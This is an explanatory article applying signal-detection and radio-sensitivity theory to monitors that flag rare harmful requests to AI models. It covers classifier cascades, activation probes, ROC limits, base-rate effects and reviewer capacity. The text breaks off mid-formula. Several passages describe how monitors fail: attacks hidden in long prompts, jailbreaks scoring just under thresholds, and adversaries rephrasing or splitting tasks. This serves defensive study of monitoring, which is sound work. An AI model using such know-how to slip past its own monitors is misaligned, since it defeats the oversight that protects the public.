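# Receiver sensitivity and misuse monitoring: do signal-to-noise limits apply to finding rare harmful requests in benign AI traffic?

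## What is the receiver-sensitivity argument, and what does a misuse monitor do?

A misuse monitor automatically scores the requests or conversations reaching an AI model and flags those that look harmful, such as requests for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network. Almost everything it scores is benign. The receiver-sensitivity argument compares this task to detecting a weak radio signal. A radio receiver's noise and the error rates its designers will tolerate determine the weakest signal it can reliably detect, and engineers can calculate that limit before building the receiver. If benign AI traffic behaves like noise, then every monitor should also have a limit on how faint a harmful request it can reliably find, and adjusting its alarm threshold will not lower that limit.

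The argument has no single author. It combines old, uncontroversial radio engineering with AI developers' descriptions of their own monitors. It is much less clear that the radio engineering applies to those monitors.

### Noise and sensitivity in a radio receiver

The noise comes from heat, which makes the charge carriers in a conductor move at random and produce a small fluctuating voltage. J. B. Johnson measured this voltage in the 1920s, and Nyquist (1928), in *Thermal Agitation of Electric Charge in Conductors*, derived its size from thermodynamics. Nyquist imagined two conductors of equal resistance and temperature, wired together so that the random voltage in each one heats the other. If either delivered more power than it received, there would be a net flow of heat between two bodies at the same temperature, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The power flows must therefore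 balance, and they must do so within every frequency band, because otherwise a filter between the conductors could produce a net flow of heat. The balance holds even if one conductor is silver and the other lead, so the noise voltage depends only on frequency, resistance and temperature. The power that each conductor passes to the other is kT per hertz of bandwidth, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins.

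Bandwidth, written B, is the width of the frequency range that a receiver admits. The thermal noise power in the receiver is kTB. Engineers conventionally take T as 290 K, close to room temperature, which makes kT about 4 × 10⁻²¹ watts per hertz.

Numbers of that size are awkward to multiply, so engineers work in decibels (dB). A power ratio in decibels is ten times its base-10 logarithm, so a tenfold ratio is 10 dB and a doubling is about 3 dB. The unit dBm gives a power relative to one milliwatt. On this scale, kT at 290 K is −174 dBm per hertz, and a bandwidth of B hertz adds 10 log₁₀ B dB.

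Real receivers add noise to the signal, and a receiver's noise figure measures how much. It is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR, signal power divided by noise power) at the input divided by the SNR at the output, expressed in decibels. Harald Friis of Bell Labs introduced the measure in 1944. According to IEEE's *Noise figure*, a perfect amplifier would have a noise figure of 0 dB, while real ones range from under 1 dB for cryogenically cooled amplifiers to 10 dB or more for general-purpose circuits. The noise floor, the level that remains when no signal is present, consists of thermal noise and the receiver's added noise.

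The last factor is the SNR that the job requires. Random noise has peaks that can trigger false alarms, so engineers set the detection threshold far enough above the average noise to make false alarms acceptably rare. The signal must be strong enough to exceed that threshold. The required SNR depends on the use. RF Cafe's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* gives 3 to 8 dB for a skilled operator watching a display and 10 to 14 dB for automatic detection.

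Adding these up gives the receiver's sensitivity, the weakest input signal that meets the requirement. The trade magazine Electronic Design prints the formula in its usual form:

sensitivity (dBm) = −174 + 10 log₁₀ B + noise figure + required SNR

For example, a receiver might have a bandwidth of 10 MHz, a noise figure of 3 dB and a required SNR of 10 dB. The bandwidth contributes 70 dB, so the noise floor is −174 + 70 + 3 = −101 dBm. The sensitivity is 10 dB higher, at −91 dBm, or a little under a trillionth of a watt.

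This sensitivity limit depends on the error rates the engineer accepts. A signal at −95 dBm is below the limit but still 6 dB above the noise floor, and an engineer who lowers the threshold will detect more such signals but also get more false alarms. (RF Cafe warns that sensitivity has no standard definition, and it distinguishes detecting a signal from being able to process it.) Part of the limit is also outside the designer's control, because no circuit design removes the thermal noise, kTB, at a given temperature and bandwidth. In the example, a flawless amplifier would improve sensitivity by only 3 dB. To improve it further, the designer has to narrow the band, which works only as long as the signal still fits inside it, or cool the equipment, as radio astronomers do according to the University of Toronto's *Noise in Radio Systems*.

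### How a misuse monitor works

When a request arrives, a monitor first turns the text into a score. Two kinds of classifier do this. One is a second language model, prompted or specially trained for the purpose. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several such classifiers running at once alongside the conversation, each checking for a different type of harm, over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Running a second model is expensive, and one as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026).

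The cheaper kind of monitor is a probe, a small model whose input is the main model's activations, which are the numerical states the main model computes anyway as it processes the request. The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by learned weights to get one number per token, then averages those numbers. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), drawing on earlier work, puts the saving in computation at about a factor of one million.

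The monitor then compares the score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the monitor flags the item; if not, the model answers as usual. A radio detector works the same way, and its operator also has to choose where to set the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For several of their test systems, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the threshold much as a radio engineer would. They set it so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the system withstood attack. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data. A false flag on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and twenty-five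 times as much as a false flag on a benign request that superficially resembles an attack.

The system may block a flagged item, log it or pass it to a person. Anthropic also lists milder and harsher responses, from adding instructions that steer the model's reply to closing the account. Often a flag leads only to a closer look. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a second classifier, which used roughly three times as much computation and made the decision. The first threshold could be loose because a mistaken flag at that stage used some extra computation but did not cause a refusal. However, a harmful exchange that the small classifier missed never reached the better one.

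OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar cascade. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, most of which may be innocent, and passes them to a slower reasoning model that blocks high-risk responses. For higher-risk uses, another classifier runs on the model's activations and pauses the reply mid-stream while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Accounts that accumulate enough risk go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer.

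Operators say openly that these systems catch legitimate users. Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin" for the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. The classifiers block some benign and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than before. In radio terms, widening the margin lowers the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) tells customers to expect that the safeguards will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

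### Four error measures

Four numbers describe how well a monitor does. The counts below are invented, for a monitor that scores about a million requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 1,090 | 999,010 | 1,000,100 |

Recall, which radio engineers call the detection probability, is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate, which they call the false-alarm probability, is the share of benign requests that the monitor flags, here 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 of 1,090, or about 8%. A reviewer who opened every flagged request would therefore find about eleven benign ones for each harmful one. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here about 0.01%.

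Changing the threshold changes both recall and the false-positive rate. At a given threshold, precision depends on how common harmful requests are, but recall and the false-positive rate do not. The meaning of these rates also depends on what the monitor scores. Kramár and colleagues score the user's input alone, Cunningham and colleagues score the model's reply together with the prompt that led to it, and account-level review covers many conversations at once. For someone who sends a hundred requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request would typically produce many more false alarms than a rate of 0.1% per account.

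### The proposed mapping

Applying the sensitivity formula to monitoring requires a counterpart for each term. A natural proposal is to treat the spread of benign traffic's scores as noise, and a request's harmful content as signal, to the extent that it raises the score. The counterpart of SNR would then be the separation, d′, which is the distance between the average harmful score and the average benign score, in standard deviations of the benign scores. Noise figure would correspond to the evidence in the text that the classifier's score doesn't capture.

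This is a hypothesis, and the noise figure is where it looks most strained, although the term does have something to describe. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on attacks they had hidden in very long prompts full of ordinary code. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of them. One that averaged over ten-token windows and kept the highest result missed 3%, with a somewhat higher false-positive rate on long benign prompts (1.2% against 0.5%). Both probes used the same model's activations, so the classifier caused the loss. A radio engineer might equally call it a bandwidth problem, since the averaging probe included a lot of irrelevant text along with the few tokens that mattered.

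An engineer can measure an amplifier's noise figure by comparing the SNR at its input with the SNR at its output, but nobody has an SNR for a request before a classifier has scored it. Developers can compare classifiers on the same data to see which loses less, but not how far the best one is from 0 dB, which would mean no loss. So when benign and harmful scores overlap, developers can't directly tell how much of the overlap comes from the traffic itself, which no classifier could remove, and how much comes from the classifier, which might be improved.

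### The four premises

With the mapping in place, the argument rests on four premises. All of them are reasonable for the textbook receiver.

1. *The noise has a known and stable distribution.* For thermal noise this follows from Nyquist's derivation: temperature and bandwidth settle the noise power, whatever the conductor consists of. The spread of benign scores depends on what people happen to ask and on the classifier that scores it, and whether it has a floor in any comparable sense is an empirical matter.

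2. *The tolerated error rates fix the required SNR.* Once the noise distribution is known, a false-alarm probability determines the threshold, and a detection probability determines how far above the noise the signal must lie. For a monitor, a tolerated false-positive rate and a desired recall would fix a required separation in the same way.

3. *Longer observation lowers the limit.* Engineers call this integration: combining several observations so that signal accumulates faster than noise. A radar receiver that adds up many pulses can work with a lower SNR per pulse than one that has to decide on a single pulse, as RF Cafe notes. The chipmaker Analog Devices' *Receiver Sensitivity Equation for Spread Spectrum Systems* gives a formula from which one can read off the size of the gain. It concerns radios that spread each bit of data over a much wider band than the bit needs. The receiver's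 processing lowers the limit by the ratio of bandwidth to bit rate, but the wider band admits more noise by the same factor. Bandwidth cancels and the bit rate remains, so at constant power, sending each bit for ten times as long lowers the limit by 10 dB. The monitoring counterpart would be to pool evidence across a conversation or an account. Anthropic does something of the kind when it condenses individual interactions into summaries and searches these for misuse that shows only in aggregate. A limit could exist without this premise. What the premise decides is whether an operator with more data can push the limit down, and how fast.

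4. *The signal does not react to the detector.* In the sensitivity formula the signal is simply a power at the input, and it stays the same wherever the engineer puts the threshold. People who want harmful help from an AI model can rephrase, split a task into innocent-looking parts or open another account. Cunningham and colleagues take it as given that adversaries typically develop new attacks to get around defences that used to work.

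## How much separation from the noise does a given error rate require?

A monitor that can flag at most one benign request in a thousand and should catch 80% of harmful ones needs a separation, d′, of about 3.9 standard deviations. This figure assumes that benign and harmful scores both follow Gaussian distributions, but it is based on an older result that assumes much less.

### Choosing between two hypotheses

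Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered a radio observer who receives a varying voltage over a set interval and has to decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. A misuse monitor similarly has to decide whether a request came from the benign population or the harmful one.

Whatever evidence the monitor has, call it x, that evidence has some probability under each hypothesis. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

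L(x) = p(x | harmful) / p(x | benign)

A likelihood ratio of 50 means that a piece of evidence appears fifty times as often among harmful requests as among benign ones. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that flagging the items whose likelihood ratio exceeds some threshold gives the highest possible recall for a fixed false-positive rate.

The reasoning is like shopping on a budget. Suppose a monitor can only sort requests into four types, with these invented frequencies:

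| Type | Share of benign requests | Share of harmful requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 20% | 200 |
| B | 0.9% | 45% | 50 |
| C | 9% | 27% | 3 |
| D | 90% | 8% | 0.09 |

Flagging a type adds its share of benign requests to the false-positive rate and its share of harmful requests to recall. If the false-positive rate can be at most 1%, the monitor should flag types A and B, for a recall of 65%. Replacing type B with a tenth of type C would use the same 0.9% of benign requests, but recall would lose 45 percentage points and gain only 2.7. Every other departure from the ranking also replaces evidence with a higher ratio with evidence with a lower one, at the same false-positive rate.

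This argument uses only the two columns of frequencies, which could have any shape, not just a bell curve. The result also depends little on how "best" is defined. In *Signal Detection Theory*, the vision scientist Michael Landy derives the rule for an observer who knows how common signals are and the loss from each kind of error, and who wants the greatest expected gain. That observer also thresholds the likelihood ratio, and the base rate and losses only determine where the threshold goes. Peterson and colleagues found that a receiver whose output is the likelihood ratio satisfies every definition of an optimum receiver then in the literature.

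So with the same evidence, recall has a ceiling at any given false-positive rate, whatever the decision rule. Better evidence can raise that ceiling because it changes the two distributions.

The theorem assumes that both distributions are known. Rudnick's *Detection in Non-Gaussian Background* points out how demanding this is even in radio, where it requires a probability density with as many dimensions as there are numbers needed to describe the receiver's input. With Gaussian noise, an engineer needs only measurable quantities such as power and correlation, which is why the theory first gave practical answers for that case.

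A classifier can estimate the likelihood ratio indirectly, which helps because nobody can write down the probability of every possible request. If developers train it to output the probability p that a request is harmful, and the training works perfectly, then p/(1 − p) equals the likelihood ratio multiplied by the ratio of harmful to benign requests in the training data. That multiplier is the same for every request, so ranking requests by p would also rank them by likelihood ratio. How close a real classifier comes to this depends on its training and on how well the training examples represent the traffic it will monitor.

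### The Gaussian case

Suppose benign and harmful scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the harmful curve shifted upwards. If scores are measured in standard deviations from the benign mean, benign scores have mean 0 and harmful scores have mean d′, both with a standard deviation of 1.

The likelihood ratio for a score x is exp(d′x − d′²/2), which increases with x. Thresholding the score is therefore the same as thresholding the likelihood ratio, and "flag anything above t" is the best rule for that score.

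Write Q(t) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies above t, so that Q(0) is 50% and Q(3.09) is 0.1%. The false-positive rate is Q(t), and a tolerated rate therefore fixes the threshold at t = Q⁻¹(false-positive rate), where Q⁻¹ runs the function backwards. The harmful curve sits d′ further up, so the share of it above the threshold is Q(t − d′). Together:

recall = Q(Q⁻¹(false-positive rate) − d′)

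Turning this around gives the separation that a pair of error rates requires, d′ = Q⁻¹(false-positive rate) − Q⁻¹(recall):

| False-positive rate | d′ for 50% recall | d′ for 80% recall | d′ for 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.17 | 3.97 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.93 | 4.74 |
| 0.001% | 4.26 | 5.11 | 5.91 |

The required separation grows slowly as the false positive rate falls. Cutting false positives a thousandfold, from 1% to 0.001%, raises the d′ needed for 80% recall by only about 60%. This is because the height of a bell curve falls as exp(−t²/2), where t is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so each further standard deviation removes a larger proportion of the remaining false positives than the one before.

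The same table shows that when a monitor's separation is fixed, recall falls sharply as the false-positive rate is lowered. With a d′ of 3, recall is 75% at a false-positive rate of 1%, 46% at 0.1% and 10% at 0.001%. Recall is even lower for weaker detectors. Landy gives an example in which an observer detects 47 of 60 signals and raises 21 false alarms in 60 trials without a signal, which makes d′ about 1.17. If limited to one false alarm per thousand trials without a signal, the same observer would detect fewer than 3% of the signals.

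d′ is a ratio of amplitudes and its square is a ratio of powers, so Landy equates the SNR with d′². By that definition, the values in the 80% recall column range from 10 to 14 dB. This happens to match the range that RF Cafe's handbook gives for automatic detection, although the radar calculation differs in its details because the exact phase of the echo is usually unknown.

The slow growth depends on the thin tails of the bell curve. If both sets of scores instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the d′ needed for 50% recall rises from 2.8 at a false-positive rate of 1% to 4.4 at 0.1% and 7.7 at 0.001%. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the bell curve, and its tails shrink only exponentially. Its required d′ is modestly higher than the Gaussian one at 1%, but almost twice as high at 0.001%. An engineer who fitted a bell curve to the middle of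 the benign scores and extrapolated could be badly wrong about the low false-positive rates that matter.

Equal widths are a separate assumption, which is often false. In 1986, the psychologist John Swets compared measures of accuracy and objected to d′ partly because it implies a fixed relationship between the two error rates as the threshold moves, whereas in measured data the relationship varies from case to case.

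### ROC curves and the area under them

Lowering the threshold traces out that relationship as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical one. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. Guessing gives the diagonal between those corners, and better monitors have curves that bow further towards the top left. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) shows that the slope at each point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold. If the curve starts out steep, the monitor's highest scores are much more common among harmful items than benign ones.

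Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, abbreviated AUROC or AUC. Landy proves that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of noise, so an area of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If the signal and noise scores follow bell curves of equal width, the area determines d′ and therefore the recall at every false-positive rate.

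Without that assumption, the area gives very little information about performance at strict thresholds. It averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each. Rates below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so a monitor that caught nothing in that range could still have an area of 0.999.

Two invented monitors both give benign items Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Monitor A gives harmful items a mean score of 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and monitor B gives them a mean score of 3.95 with a standard deviation of 2. Each monitor has an area under the ROC curve of 0.96.

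| False-positive rate | Recall of monitor A | Recall of monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 91% |
| 1% | 24% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 67% |

At a false-positive rate of 10%, monitors A and B catch almost the same number of harmful items. At 0.1%, monitor B catches about fifty times as many as monitor A, because monitor A's scores for harmful items cluster just below the stricter thresholds.

Real detectors can fail in the same way as monitor A. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look in a model's internal states for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's safety training. On one family of attacks against Meta's Llama 2, a detector had an area of 0.942 but flagged only 11% of the attacks at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. If the scores had followed equal-width bell curves with that area, it would have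 flagged about 72%. Lowering the threshold raised the measured false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and recall from 11% to 100%, so nearly all the missed attacks must have scored just under the original threshold.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a less extreme case. A monitor for AI agents had an area under the ROC curve of 0.957, but with false positives capped at 5% it caught 64% of its targets, below the 80% requirement fixed in advance.

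A change to a classifier can improve its average performance but lower recall at the low false-positive rates that matter here. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict with the same classifiers answering directly. Reasoning generally improved overall accuracy. But for a safety classifier built on Llama 3, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. For a model that detects fabricated answers, reasoning raised the area under the curve but lowered recall at false-positive rates below 1%.

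Chegini and colleagues traced the loss to the tails of the score distributions. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. A few benign items with near-certain scores barely affect average accuracy, but when few false alarms are allowed, they push the threshold above the scores of many harmful items.

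Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a stated low false-positive rate, but this requires far more benign data. Their benign test sets held 500 prompts each, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce an average of half a false alarm per set. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) compromises by measuring the area under the ROC curve with false-positive rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, which makes the result steadier than recall at a single threshold, though it still excludes rates below 0.1%.

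### From radar to general use

The mathematics applies beyond radio. Neyman and Pearson wrote about statistical tests in general and published their theorem five years before Britain's first military radar system went into operation.

Wartime radar engineers reached a special case of it by another route. In 1943 D. O. North of the electronics company RCA worked out which filter gives the highest SNR for a pulse of known shape. The answer, the matched filter, multiplies the incoming voltage at each moment by a copy of the expected pulse and adds up the products. Write the input samples as x₁, x₂ and so on, the pulse as s₁, s₂ and so on, and let the noise be Gaussian and independent from sample to sample, with variance σ². The likelihood ratio is then given by

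log L = Σsᵢxᵢ/σ² − Σsᵢ²/(2σ²)

Only the first term depends on the input, so thresholding the matched filter's output is the same as thresholding the likelihood ratio. The filter achieves a separation of d′ = √(Σsᵢ²)/σ, which depends on the pulse's total energy but not its shape.

The filter needs an exact copy of the signal, and a misuse monitor has no copy of the harmful request it is looking for. Radio engineers faced a similar problem. Peterson and colleagues worked through seven cases, including some in which the observer doesn't know when the signal starts or what its frequency is, and calculated how such uncertainty affects detection.

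*The history of the ROC curve* (Huijzer.xyz, 2024) describes a search that found no evidence for the popular story that wartime radar operators used ROC curves. British operators judged the trace on the screen by eye. The earliest documents the search found that use the name are 1953 reports by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox.

Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, according to Acoustics Today (2021). Their colleague Spike Tanner applied the theory to human perception, and David Green and Swets later developed it into a general account of how people detect sights and sounds. It appealed to psychologists because it separates how well a person can hear a faint tone from how ready the person is to say "yes". Ashby and Wenger report that in thousands of applications, making the stimulus stronger has mostly changed d′, while changing the rewards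 for right and wrong answers has mostly moved the threshold.

From there the method spread to any task with a score and a cut-off. Landy lists baggage screening and reading medical images as examples. Salmon (2026), in *ROC Curve and Precision-Recall*, applies it to Covid-19 antibody tests, with "healthy" as the noise. In the 1990s, machine-learning researchers widely adopted ROC curves to compare classifiers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies d′ to language models, to separate how well a model distinguishes when it should act from how readily it acts.

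## What does rarity add to the requirement?

A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces ten thousand false flags across ten million benign conversations, whether the traffic contains a thousand harmful conversations or ten. The rarer the harm, the lower the false-positive rate must be for a reasonable share of flags to be correct. Lowering it requires more separation between benign and harmful scores, but the extra separation is small if the scores are Gaussian.

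### From base rate to precision

Write π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate. A share πR of all traffic is both harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F is benign and flagged. Precision is the harmful part of the total:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Odds are often easier to work with. Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives

true flags / false flags = (π / (1 − π)) × (R / F)

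so a flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by R/F. For half of all flags to be correct, F has to be about πR. Recall can't exceed 100%, which means that F can't be higher than roughly the base rate itself. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor with a false-positive rate above one in 100,000 will be wrong more often than right when it flags something.

People tend to forget about π, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

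### Axelsson's intrusion detectors

Axelsson wrote about software that watches a computer network's logs for break-ins, a task structured much like misuse monitoring. The example is an imaginary site with a few tens of workstations that writes a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, make the base rate 20 in a million. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is about 66%. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only to 58%.

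Grouping the records into 100,000 events of ten each makes the 66% easy to check. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 then gives one false alarm a day alongside two real ones, so two in three alarms are real. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would give a hundred false alarms a day and a precision of about 2%, at which point, Axelsson writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

So the false-positive rate limits such a system much more than recall does. The longer version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compares the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would have been genuine. The detectors that looked for anything unusual did worst. Some others came close to the required performance,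 including the best system in a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. However, detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply on attacks the systems hadn't seen before.

Axelsson acknowledges that the base rate was an assumption and leaves open whether better detectors could meet the standard. But the arithmetic carries over to AI because it works for any detector and any base rate.

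### An AI example

In an invented example, an AI service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so each day it raises about 100,000 false flags and 78 true ones, a precision of 0.08%.

Raising precision to 50% means allowing only 78 false flags a day, a false-positive rate of about 8 in a million. If scores are Gaussian with equal widths, the formula from the previous section gives

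d′ = Q⁻¹(0.0000078) − Q⁻¹(0.78) = 4.32 + 0.77 ≈ 5.1

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the same recall would need a d′ of only 3.1.

Benchmarks can hide this difference because researchers fill them with harmful examples. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built a collection of AI-agent transcripts, one part of which has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 benign ones. With that mixture, a monitor with 78% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have 99% precision. To avoid this problem, they report recall with false positives capped at 10%, instead of a common score that depends on the share of harmful items. A 10% cap is still very loose for rare misuse, since it would allow a million false flags a day in the invented service.

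*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict unethical actions before they happen. It adjusts for the base rate by calculating what the models' precision would be if 8% of cases were unethical, a stand-in based on how often users make malicious requests. None of the models met its standard of at least 75% recall and 70% precision. At an 8% base rate, a monitor with 75% recall could meet the precision standard with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8%. At the invented service's base rate, it would need a false-positive rate of about 3 in a million, nearly nine thousand times lower.

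### Why rarity costs so little separation

As the previous section showed, the required d′ grows slowly as the false-positive rate falls. The table holds recall at 78% and precision at 50% as harmful conversations become rarer. The last column gives d′² in decibels, the unit radio engineers use for SNR.

| Harmful conversations per 10 million | Tolerable false positives per million | Required d′ | d′² in dB |
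|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78 | 4.55 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 5.09 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 5.58 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 6.02 | 15.6 |

Making harmful traffic ten times rarer adds only about 0.5 to the required d′, or less than 1 dB, because the tail of a bell curve falls so steeply. *Distilled Sensing* (Haupt, Castro and Nowak, 2010) quotes a standard bound that the share of a bell curve more than t standard deviations above the mean is at most exp(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)). Cutting that share tenfold means increasing t²/2 by roughly 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, which raises t by about 2.3/t. At a threshold of 4.3, this is about half a standard deviation, and the increase gets smaller as the threshold rises.

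Rarity adds little to the required d′ because Gaussian tails are thin. With the heavier tails of a Laplace distribution, every tenfold drop in the base rate would add about 1.6 to the required d′, however rare the harm already was.

Even with Gaussian scores, rarity is easy to handle only if the operator can increase the separation between harmful and benign scores. Suppose the monitor's d′ remains 5.1 while harmful conversations fall from 100 a day to 10. With the same threshold, precision drops from 50% to 9%. Raising the threshold to restore 50% precision reduces recall from 78% to 59%. Weaker monitors do far worse. With a d′ of 3, reaching 50% precision on the original traffic would require a threshold so high that the monitor caught only about two of the 100 harmful conversations.

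### Costs, reviewers and the threshold

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how many flags people have time to review, so it need not give 50% precision.

Spam filtering gives a simple version of the expected-loss calculation. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues treat blocking a legitimate message as λ times as bad as letting a spam message through. If a message has probability p of being spam, blocking it has an expected loss of λ(1 − p), and letting it through has an expected loss of p. The filter should therefore block the message when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

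*An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* sets λ according to what the filter does with suspected spam. If the filter deletes the message, λ is 999, so it should act only when the probability of spam is above 99.9%. If it returns the message to the sender with instructions for reaching the recipient another way, λ is 9 and the threshold is 90%. If it only marks the message as likely spam, λ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The paper concludes that a filter with high recall and precision was still "not viable" when it deleted what it caught, but was useful with a safety net, such as a private address to which senders could resend a blocked message.

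For dangerous misuse, a miss is usually worse than a false flag. Choosing the threshold that gives the invented service 50% precision already implies this. Half of all its flags are correct, but a conversation that only just reaches the threshold has about an 8% chance of being harmful, so flagging it makes sense only if a miss is at least twelve times as bad as a false flag. If a miss were a thousand times as bad, the best threshold would be lower, and the monitor would raise about 2,800 false flags a day to catch 95 of the 100 harmful conversations.

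Somebody may have to read those flags. Pramod and colleagues treat the capacity for human review as a fixed budget and look for the monitor and threshold that detect the most within it. With a d′ of 5.1, the invented service would get the following from different budgets:

| Conversations reviewed per day | Harmful ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71 | 71% |
| 156 | 78 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9% |
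| 10,000 | 98 | 1% |

Increasing daily reviews from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only seven harmful conversations, and reviewers might not recognise them. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and the effect has proved hard to reduce.

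If reviewers of conversations had the same miss rates, they would recognise about 73 harmful conversations in the queue of 156, but only about 68 in the queue of 10,000, despite doing 64 times as much work. The exact rates may not carry over, because reading a conversation is a different task from searching an image. But Axelsson had a similar worry about alarms and, drawing on studies of operators in power stations and other plants, thought that most people would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

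Automatic blocking doesn't have this problem, because nobody has to read the flags. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the invented service would block about 10,000 benign conversations a day, and fewer than 1% of its blocks would be correct. Precision that low would waste a reviewer's time, but users are affected by the false-positive rate. An average user would have one conversation in a thousand blocked, and could often just rephrase the request. An operator might accept very low precision for a block that users can easily get around by legitimate means, but still want high precision before closing an account, where a mistake harms the user much more.

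### Knowing that misuse is present

So far the monitor's task has been to identify which conversations are harmful. Sometimes an operator might only want to know whether the traffic contains a certain kind of misuse, and much weaker signals can be enough for that.

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies this problem for a large number of scores. Either all n scores come from a standard bell curve, or a small fraction come from one with its mean shifted up by μ. The paper's method, higher criticism, develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey. He told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many thresholds. At each, it counts the scores above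 the threshold, subtracts the number expected from noise alone, and divides by the standard deviation of the count under noise alone. The test statistic is the largest result.

In one simulation, 1,000 scores in a million were shifted up by about 2.04. Noise alone would put about 22 scores in a million above 4.08, and the shifted items add about 21 more. The total of 43 is more than four standard deviations above the count expected from noise alone, which is clear evidence that some scores are shifted. But about half of the 43 are noise, and the scores don't show which half. An operator who wanted 50% precision could identify only about 18 of the 1,000 shifted items.

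There is an exact boundary for this kind of detection as n grows. Write the fraction of shifted items as n^(−β), so that a larger β means rarer items, and the shift as μ = √(2r ln n), so that a larger r means a stronger signal. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, the boundary is

r = β − 1/2

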